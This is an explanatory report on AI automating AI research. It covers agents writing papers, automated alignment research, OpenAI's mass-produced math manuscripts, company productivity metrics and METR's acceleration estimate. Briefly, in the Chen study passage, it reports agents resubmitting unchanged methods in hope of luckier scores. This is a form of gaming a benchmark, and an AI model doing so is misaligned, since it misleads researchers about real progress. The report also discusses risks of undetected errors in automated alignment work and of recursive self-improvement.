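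The tasks also have clearer instructions than real work and can be scored automatically, so the measurement leaves out much of the effort of checking results. Becker and colleagues saw early evidence of this in their own projects, where agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a requested change but tended to omit required tests and documentation, which a person would then have to notice and add.

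### AI systems that write whole papers

A research project requires decisions that METR's tasks mostly settle in advance, such as what would count as an answer. Some companies have tested whether AI systems can handle these decisions by having them carry out entire studies and sending the papers to reviewers. The best-known system is the AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Its second version generates an idea, tries many variations of an experiment, pursues the most promising ones and writes up the results.

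*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that three manuscripts by Sakana's AI system entered blind review at an ICLR 2025 workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it under a prior agreement. Zochi, a system from the company Intology, produced a paper that was accepted to the main programme of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

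One success in three attempts is weak evidence, because reviewers' decisions are partly random and workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference. If reviewers accepted papers at random at the main ICLR conference's 2026 rate of 27%, at least one of three would get in 61% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues add that AI systems can produce papers so cheaply that a developer could submit dozens and announce only the acceptances. Sakana did disclose all three of its results.

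Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried a different test, called a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent each of the main research questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. Those researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent could not have found the answer online or in its training data, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

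One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for spreadsheet-like tables no longer resembles its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips for experiments and full access to the web. They could also get feedback on their drafts from AI reviewing tools.

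The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The organisers fixed a fault in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Even so, the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the ones the authors had first tried, but dropped them after disappointing results on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other gave up on six approaches within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time arguing that no good detector of the kind it had looked for could exist. One of the graders, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap", since a few failed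 attempts don't show that nothing would work. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, in case the first set-up had held the agents back. This agent did find a realistic dataset, but it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on early ideas, and again produced no new method.

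Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The graders might also have favoured their own approach. Some members of the core team had publicly doubted that runaway AI progress is near, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. The scores are too low for a little bias to explain, but the tested models already had stronger successors by September 2026. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's ability to do advanced AI research.

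### Research with a score to improve

Agents did much better when the experimenters gave them a score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour in small language models. Their study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, was carried out partly at Anthropic and covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, inventing facts, and flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes.

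Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, a trained model's score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that training had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

If the original model scored 0.6 and the trained one 0.7, training closed a quarter of the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. Because a geometric mean multiplies the values, a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the rest.

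Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier work, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. Each agent posted its results to a forum where the others could build on them. In a single comparison, removing the forum reduced the share of the gap they closed from 23.3% to 17.1%. This is slight but direct evidence that sharing results quickly helps AI agents do research, as it helps human researchers.

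The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept their advantage on larger models and mostly did well in open-ended conversations designed to provoke the failure. These results make it unlikely that the agents had only learned to satisfy the original tests.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On the seven failures these ideas addressed, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Reaching that point cost around $130 in model use, at about $4 an hour for each agent, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a human researcher's time.

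But the agents had a large advantage, because they could see their scores and try again, while the people submitted one idea and never learned how it did. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts. Scores vary by chance, so the highest of 150 tends to overstate how good the method is. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 methods (2.4% of the total) for cheating, and 26 of those were unchanged methods that agents had resubmitted in the hope of a luckier score.

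Success was easier to check here than in the shadow evaluations. People had already decided what counted as a failure and built tests for it. A computer could score an attempt without an expert reading it, and each attempt took about half an hour. An agent with poor judgement could therefore try its ideas and discard the bad ones. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such score, and they mistook the results of badly designed experiments for answers.

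In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model than itself. After about 60 hours, the model from its best attempt scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This is one of the closest tests so far of AI helping to build its successor. But the training changed how safely the model behaved, not how good it was at research, so the test does not show that the successor would speed up research more.

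Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues explain why this matters in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Even if AI systems doing research do not intend to deceive anyone, they may make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had made a model safe. The same problem could arise in the research that now looks easiest to automate if the benchmark is faulty.

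### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They covered 372 problems, including several famous ones. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took computing power equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

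Checking the results takes far longer than that. If an expert needed one 40-hour week for each of the 372 results, which is optimistic for long-standing open problems, one person would need more than seven years to check them all. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at just ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* and noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

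Computers can do part of the checking. Mathematicians can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and software then verifies every step. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. However, Lean only confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in code, and that statement may differ from the original problem. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the statements matched.

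OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised another 14 to correct proofs, statements and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. This share doesn't measure the error rate, because OpenAI found the problems in its own audit and a company representative said that it had published about half of the results without full verification, as Fakti reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

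Outside checking has been slower. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings at the time of the release, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Outsiders have more thoroughly examined an earlier result, the solution OpenAI announced in September to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the paper with its computer-checked Lean proof and found that the two made different arguments. It took outsiders about a month to establish this, though Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem.

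Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether it properly credits its sources. Scientific American reported that experts who read an earlier set of ten results from OpenAI found that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Without proper citations, it is harder for readers to judge how much the AI contributed.

OpenAI changed its approach for the results it announced later in October. For a computer science result, it released the model's output and asked outside specialists to examine and explain it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. For a physics result, it left the decision about publication to a committee of five physicists, who are withholding the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is right. How fast results are released then depends on how fast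 people can check them, even though the model can produce more at any time.

The manuscripts could still be a major advance. Nothing found in October suggests that most of them are wrong, and other mathematicians can use a correct result as soon as they trust it. But a count of new mathematics papers would have risen by 722 on the first day, and OpenAI withdrew three of those papers on the second.

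### Which stages of research have sped up

The evidence that AI speeds up research work is strongest for coding. The Google trial found a speedup, METR's second trial probably understated one, and agents now complete the programming for whole studies. Even specialists did not generally expect that last result. Before the shadow evaluations, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question thought the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix. But faster coding, like faster writing, does not speed up the other stages of a project.

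Agents can also run many experiments, at least small ones. Chen and colleagues' agents tried more methods in two days than a person could, but each trial took only half an hour on one chip. Neither their study nor the shadow evaluations tested whether agents can get more out of a fixed supply of computing power than people can, which is what matters if experiments are the bottleneck. The weak datasets in the shadow evaluations suggest that agents may waste some of the computing power they are given.

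AI has not been shown to help with choosing research questions. People picked the question in every one of these studies, and in Chen and colleagues' study they also built the tests. Agents were reasonably good at deciding what to try first once someone else had chosen the question. Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own, and the two groups did about equally well. When agents have a score to guide them, a poor first choice does little harm. No study has tested whether agents can recognise a question worth months of work.

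Judging results has improved where a computer can check them, as with Lean proofs and benchmarks. Where no such check exists, the evidence is mixed. The AI reviewer built into the shadow evaluations never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it buried the serious ones among minor complaints, and the agents added caveats when they should have started again. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the built-in reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected anything, because the agents never gave it a good paper to review.

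## What AI companies measure in their own research

Trials of AI's effect on research have covered small groups and short tasks. AI companies can follow their whole research staff for months, and they know what their staff spend, build and abandon. But they choose what to publish. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, outside knowledge of how far AI research is automated depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

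Some of the published measures track how much work AI does, and others track how fast the resulting models improve. The table starts with measures of AI's work and ends with measures of model improvement.

| Measure | Company | Who defined and rated it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time of AI agents | OpenAI | OpenAI | None reported |
| Share of code written by AI | Anthropic | Anthropic | METR saw related data in 2026 |
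| Speed-up of training code | Anthropic | Anthropic set the task and timed the result | None reported |
| Share of research that AI leads | Anthropic | Epoch AI defined the scale, and Anthropic's own models gave the ratings | Planned |
| "Automated research intern" | OpenAI | OpenAI | None reported |
| Staff estimates of their own uplift | Anthropic | Anthropic's staff | METR saw the answers |
| Pace at which models improve | Anthropic | Anthropic built the index, and METR estimated the change | METR, using unpublished data |

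### Agents' hours and lines of code

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, until June 2026, the coding agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the people there worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. A researcher who kept four agents running for about six hours a day would match that average. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000.

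The 3.1 figure counts the time agents spend running, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday. A faster agent doing the same work in half the time would lower the figure. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Google has said that AI writes 75% of its code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

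The percentage of code written by AI depends on which code a company counts. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code that never reach the shared codebase. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and seven months later he suggested that it was doing so at Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disputed this earlier claim about Anthropic.

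The share of code written by AI doesn't show how much faster a company is working. If AI writes 80% of the lines, the company may be producing five times as much code with the same human effort, or the same amount with a fifth of the typing. Anthropic therefore also reports lines merged per engineer per day, which stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and were eight times higher in the second quarter of 2026 than in 2024.

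Together, the two figures show how rough such counts are. If Claude wrote 80% of the code, it accounts for 6.4 of the eight units, which leaves 1.6. That is more than an engineer's total output in 2024, although engineers were supposedly typing much less. Machines probably produced much of the remainder too. Anthropic says it includes automatically generated files and some of Claude's work that its method misses.

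Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the new code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes may well be valuable, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, since it would probably never have assigned anyone to the job.

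Independent studies of software output show that a large increase in coding can lead to a much smaller increase in finished products. He and colleagues (July 2026) found 2.09 times as many code contributions per developer at one firm. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while releases rose by only 30% and downloads showed no matching increase. At the upper figure, coding activity per release more than doubled. The releases may have been better, though the downloads give little sign of it, or testing, reviewing and deciding what to build may have become the slow part. A similar gap would be harder to detect inside an AI company, because experiments there have no release dates or download counts.

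### From faster coding to faster research

If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, the uplift for the whole is

uplift = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 40 of them coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes four hours and everything else still takes 60, so the project takes 64 hours, which is about 1.6 times faster.

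| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | 52 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.65 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 92% | 2.6 | 5.8 | 10.2 | 12.5 |

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. Anthropic reports this effect in its own work. As engineers merged more code, human review became a new bottleneck. Staff also came up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue.

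The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, they will write more code when it takes little effort to produce, and some of the extra code may save time elsewhere, for example by catching a faulty experiment before it runs. The formula is still a useful check on large claims. Researchers cannot become four times as fast overall unless AI takes over at least three-quarters of their work, however quickly it does that part.

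Anthropic gives every new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to speed the code up as much as it can while still passing a fixed set of tests. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up.

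The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was. An exercise might run in one minute instead of 52, while a full training run that engineers had already tuned might go from 52 days to 50. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up. The exercise does allow comparisons between models, or between a model and a person, on identical code, and those comparisons show clear progress.

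Even a real 52-fold speedup would apply to only one part of research. If that part made up 40% of the work, increasing its speedup from 3 to 52 times would raise the overall speedup from 1.4 to 1.65 times. The exercise also sets the goal and scoring method in advance, and AI agents have done best in experiments under those conditions.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which AI agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

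Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had made a wrong choice, showed various models only what had happened up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview was judged better 64% of the time in April 2026.

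In all of these cases, the person had chosen badly. In 127 others, where the person's next move was already strong, the models made the better choice only about 20% of the time. If both rates hold for Mythos Preview, it would make the better choice more than half the time only if at least 68% of the person's decisions were bad. The improvement from 51% to 64% is still informative because Anthropic gave every model the same cases. With 129 cases, though, a few points either way could be chance.

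### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how far AI has taken over the company's research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

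Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work in August was either collaboration with Claude (AL3) or led by Claude (AL4), so collaboration made up roughly two-thirds of the total. None of the work had reached AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents. The models may overrate Claude's contribution. The documents could also overstate it, if staff became more inclined to credit Claude for work they would once have described as their own. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months seems too large for these effects alone to explain, but they make the exact figure doubtful.

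The share of research tasks led by AI can rise without people handing over any of their work. A company might have 100 research tasks, all led by people, and then add 35 that are worth doing only because an AI can lead them. AI would then lead 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, and people would have as much work as before. Whether the company's research had sped up would depend on how much the 35 new tasks were worth.

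Spending may be harder to inflate than a rating. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of research spending, which is the part that goes to computing power and other equipment instead of staff. If AI takes over researchers' work, that share should rise. It would also rise if a company simply trained larger models, so other measures are needed too. The paper also proposes that companies track whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Anthropic has released related data for a sample week in July 2026, when safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI systems were directing.

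Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations check such numbers. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises them access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams.

OpenAI uses a milestone instead of an index. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had one. It defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wrote this definition itself and used its own measurements to decide that it had met the goal.

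OpenAI's data support a narrower claim than the word "intern" suggests. Agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July 2026, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex, so they presumably needed even more on tasks lasting days. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out sessions where the result was uncertain. If difficult tasks have uncertain results more often than easy ones, the reported success rates are too high.

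OpenAI's most persuasive evidence, though minor, may be that its researchers now post fewer requests per day for technical help in an internal channel. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting also saw attendance drop in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Nobody was trying to raise or lower these numbers, and these declines suggest that agents have saved time for the people who used to answer the questions. OpenAI also reports a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026, though it notes that its computing power had also grown. High-level planning remained a minimal part of agents' output.

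### What staff believe about their own speed

The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people across its research teams. They estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, and the median answer was about 4 times. They counted only projects they would have worked on anyway, which sensibly leaves out jobs such as the 800 fixes. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about what the question covered.

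By October, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The estimates came from informal polls on Slack. METR considers them very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

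METR had raised similar doubts in May about a different staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own research on how badly people judge their uplift from AI. In its first trial, AI slowed programmers down without their noticing, and they overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same proportional error would reduce Anthropic's figure of 4 to about 2.7, though nobody knows whether the error stays the same as the tools improve.

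Under Amdahl's law, a 12-fold gain is possible only if AI has cut the time needed for at least 92% of these people's previous work to almost nothing. That may be true of someone whose job was mostly writing code, but it is less likely for someone who has to wait for experiments to finish.

Large personal gains can also produce only a modest gain for the company, because research depends on computing power too. If labour has a weight of one-third, making everyone 12 times as productive multiplies research effort by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. After Mythos Preview arrived, Todd similarly judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress greatly.

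### Whether Anthropic's models are improving faster

In September 2026 Amodei said that AI's part in building AI had sped up progress. The same month, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. The two statements are compatible, since progress can speed up without doubling. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model that month, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.) The later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times.

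Public evidence did not clearly show that AI progress had sped up. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also from September, Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The best scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index had followed roughly the same trend since 2024. thezvi concedes that anyone who looked only at released models could have seen a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress, but argues that the companies' unreleased models had moved ahead of the trend.

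METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 key staff, and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. In findings published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

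The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR had results from newer models. Much of the increase in the estimates from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 therefore comes from better data about the same period, rather than from AI's help growing month to month.

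METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and would have raised the pace to about 1.7 on its own. METR's central estimate is therefore consistent with Anthropic's finding that AI has not doubled the pace. The top of the confidence interval, 2.8, would contradict that finding, because 80% of the increase would bring the pace to about 2.4.

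The attribution to AI rests partly on ruling out other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since then. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from using AI as an assistant, and less from work that AI did by itself. A company can therefore speed up considerably while AI leads only a quarter of its research.

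METR gives two reasons the estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models improve fastest on those. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. Because METR studied one company, some of the doubling could also be Anthropic catching up with its rivals. That would help explain why improvement in the industry's best scores had not sped up as much by September.

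Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says in the public version that much of the missing evidence could support more than one interpretation, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

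Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping. He also promised that Anthropic would publish a report with its own analysis in the following weeks.

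METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 had understated how much AI development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors like to see rapid progress, but rapid progress also invites regulation and could trigger restrictions under the company's own safety rules.

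A doubled pace could be a one-time increase or the start of a longer acceleration, depending on what might hold research back next. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would seriously limit progress in the following 12 months. It has little confidence in that judgement, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version.

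## What experts expect from automated AI research

METR's figures describe one company up to October 2026. Forecasts of what comes next range from AI outdoing the best human researchers in 2027 to no generally human-level AI before mid-century. The forecasters disagree about how research works, but they also answered different questions, and some have a stake in the outcome.

### A survey designed around AI research

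The Forecasting Research Institute designed the fourth survey of its LEAP panel around the idea that AI could set off an explosion of capabilities by helping to improve itself. Panelists answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has more than 330 experts and 60 "superforecasters", people whose forecasts were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. Most of the experts probably do not build AI. Of the 277 who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) a few months earlier, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and the other 157 were economists or staff at policy think tanks.

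The highlights in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cover measurable signs of automation but include no direct estimate of how fast AI will improve.

| Question | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies with up to one year of experience, 2040 | 7.8% | 10% |
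| Year when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees first report valuations of $10 billion or more | 2032 | 2033 |
| Worldwide capacity of hyperscale data centres, end of 2030 | 92 gigawatts | 86 gigawatts |

The share of junior hires was already 7%, down from 15% in 2023. Some panelists blamed AI for the drop and others blamed the economy, so the forecast is weak evidence about automation. Experts also expected the leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million, or growth of about 7% a year. If AI did most of the work at these companies by then, each remaining employee should account for far more value, so the median expert either did not expect that much automation or thought investors had already overpaid.

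The forecast closest to AI research was for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. Panelists had disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each. A model that solves a third of such problems on average would, by chance, get three or fewer of the 15 right about a fifth of the time. The size of the jump is therefore uncertain, but the panel's forecast for 2030 was clearly too low.

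Something similar happened in the panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel forecast the length of software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter version of METR's time horizon. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results at 3.1 hours.

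Experts expected this horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, or one every 23 months if the horizon reaches eight hours at the end of 2030. METR's 50% horizon had been doubling about every three months since 2024.

Forecasters sometimes expect too much progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a case in which they expected scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, to rise from 72% to around 90% during 2025, but the scores ended up nearer 80%. Still, the LEAP panel's forecasts about research-related skills have mostly been too cautious, which is a reason to lean towards the faster end of its range.

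The eighth survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

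Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. The chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, so it doesn't reach 50% until later. Interpolating between the experts' median of 2050 and their upper quartile of 2065 gives about 2057.

For the AGI question, panelists also have to predict what the panel will agree on, which can differ slightly from what will be true. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question for this reason. Panelists predicted what percentage of the 2030 panel would describe AI progress as "rapid", but the institute presented their answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that 30% of a divided panel will say "rapid" should answer 30%, however fast they expect progress to be. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood.

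### How likely is a threefold acceleration?

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters directly about acceleration. METR chose the experts for their experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and one of them had a doctorate in computer science.

The study measured progress by growth in "effective compute", which combines larger computing budgets with better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need half as much computing power to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

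This threshold is higher than it may sound. Suppose effective compute had grown tenfold a year, or a millionfold over the six years. At triple the pace, it would grow a millionfold in two years, or a thousandfold a year. The two years also had to end before 2029, so they had to begin by the start of 2027. Someone who expected AI to transform research in 2028 could reasonably have given a low probability.

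Participants then gave new probabilities on the assumption that AI had reached various milestones by 2027.

| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Over 50% | Divided, some much more sceptical |

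RE-Bench made little difference to the forecasts because many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027. One wrote that the benchmark did not seem to capture novelty and open-ended planning. Month-long projects brought the two groups' median forecasts close together, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. METR took this as partial support for using longer tasks to judge whether AI can automate research.

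These groups are too small to show what experts in general believe. With ten people, the median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. If those were 5% and 11%, the median would be 8%, but it would drop to 5% or less if one person who answered 11% or more had said 2% instead. METR calls some of the figures fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The study is more useful for identifying evidence that might change people's minds.

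Experts and superforecasters agreed about acceleration but not about its effects. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving of world energy use in a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained because superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the damage.

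The doubling that METR later found at Anthropic is below the study's threshold. It also covers only one company and uses 2024–2025 as its baseline, so it cannot settle the question.

### Company targets and personal odds

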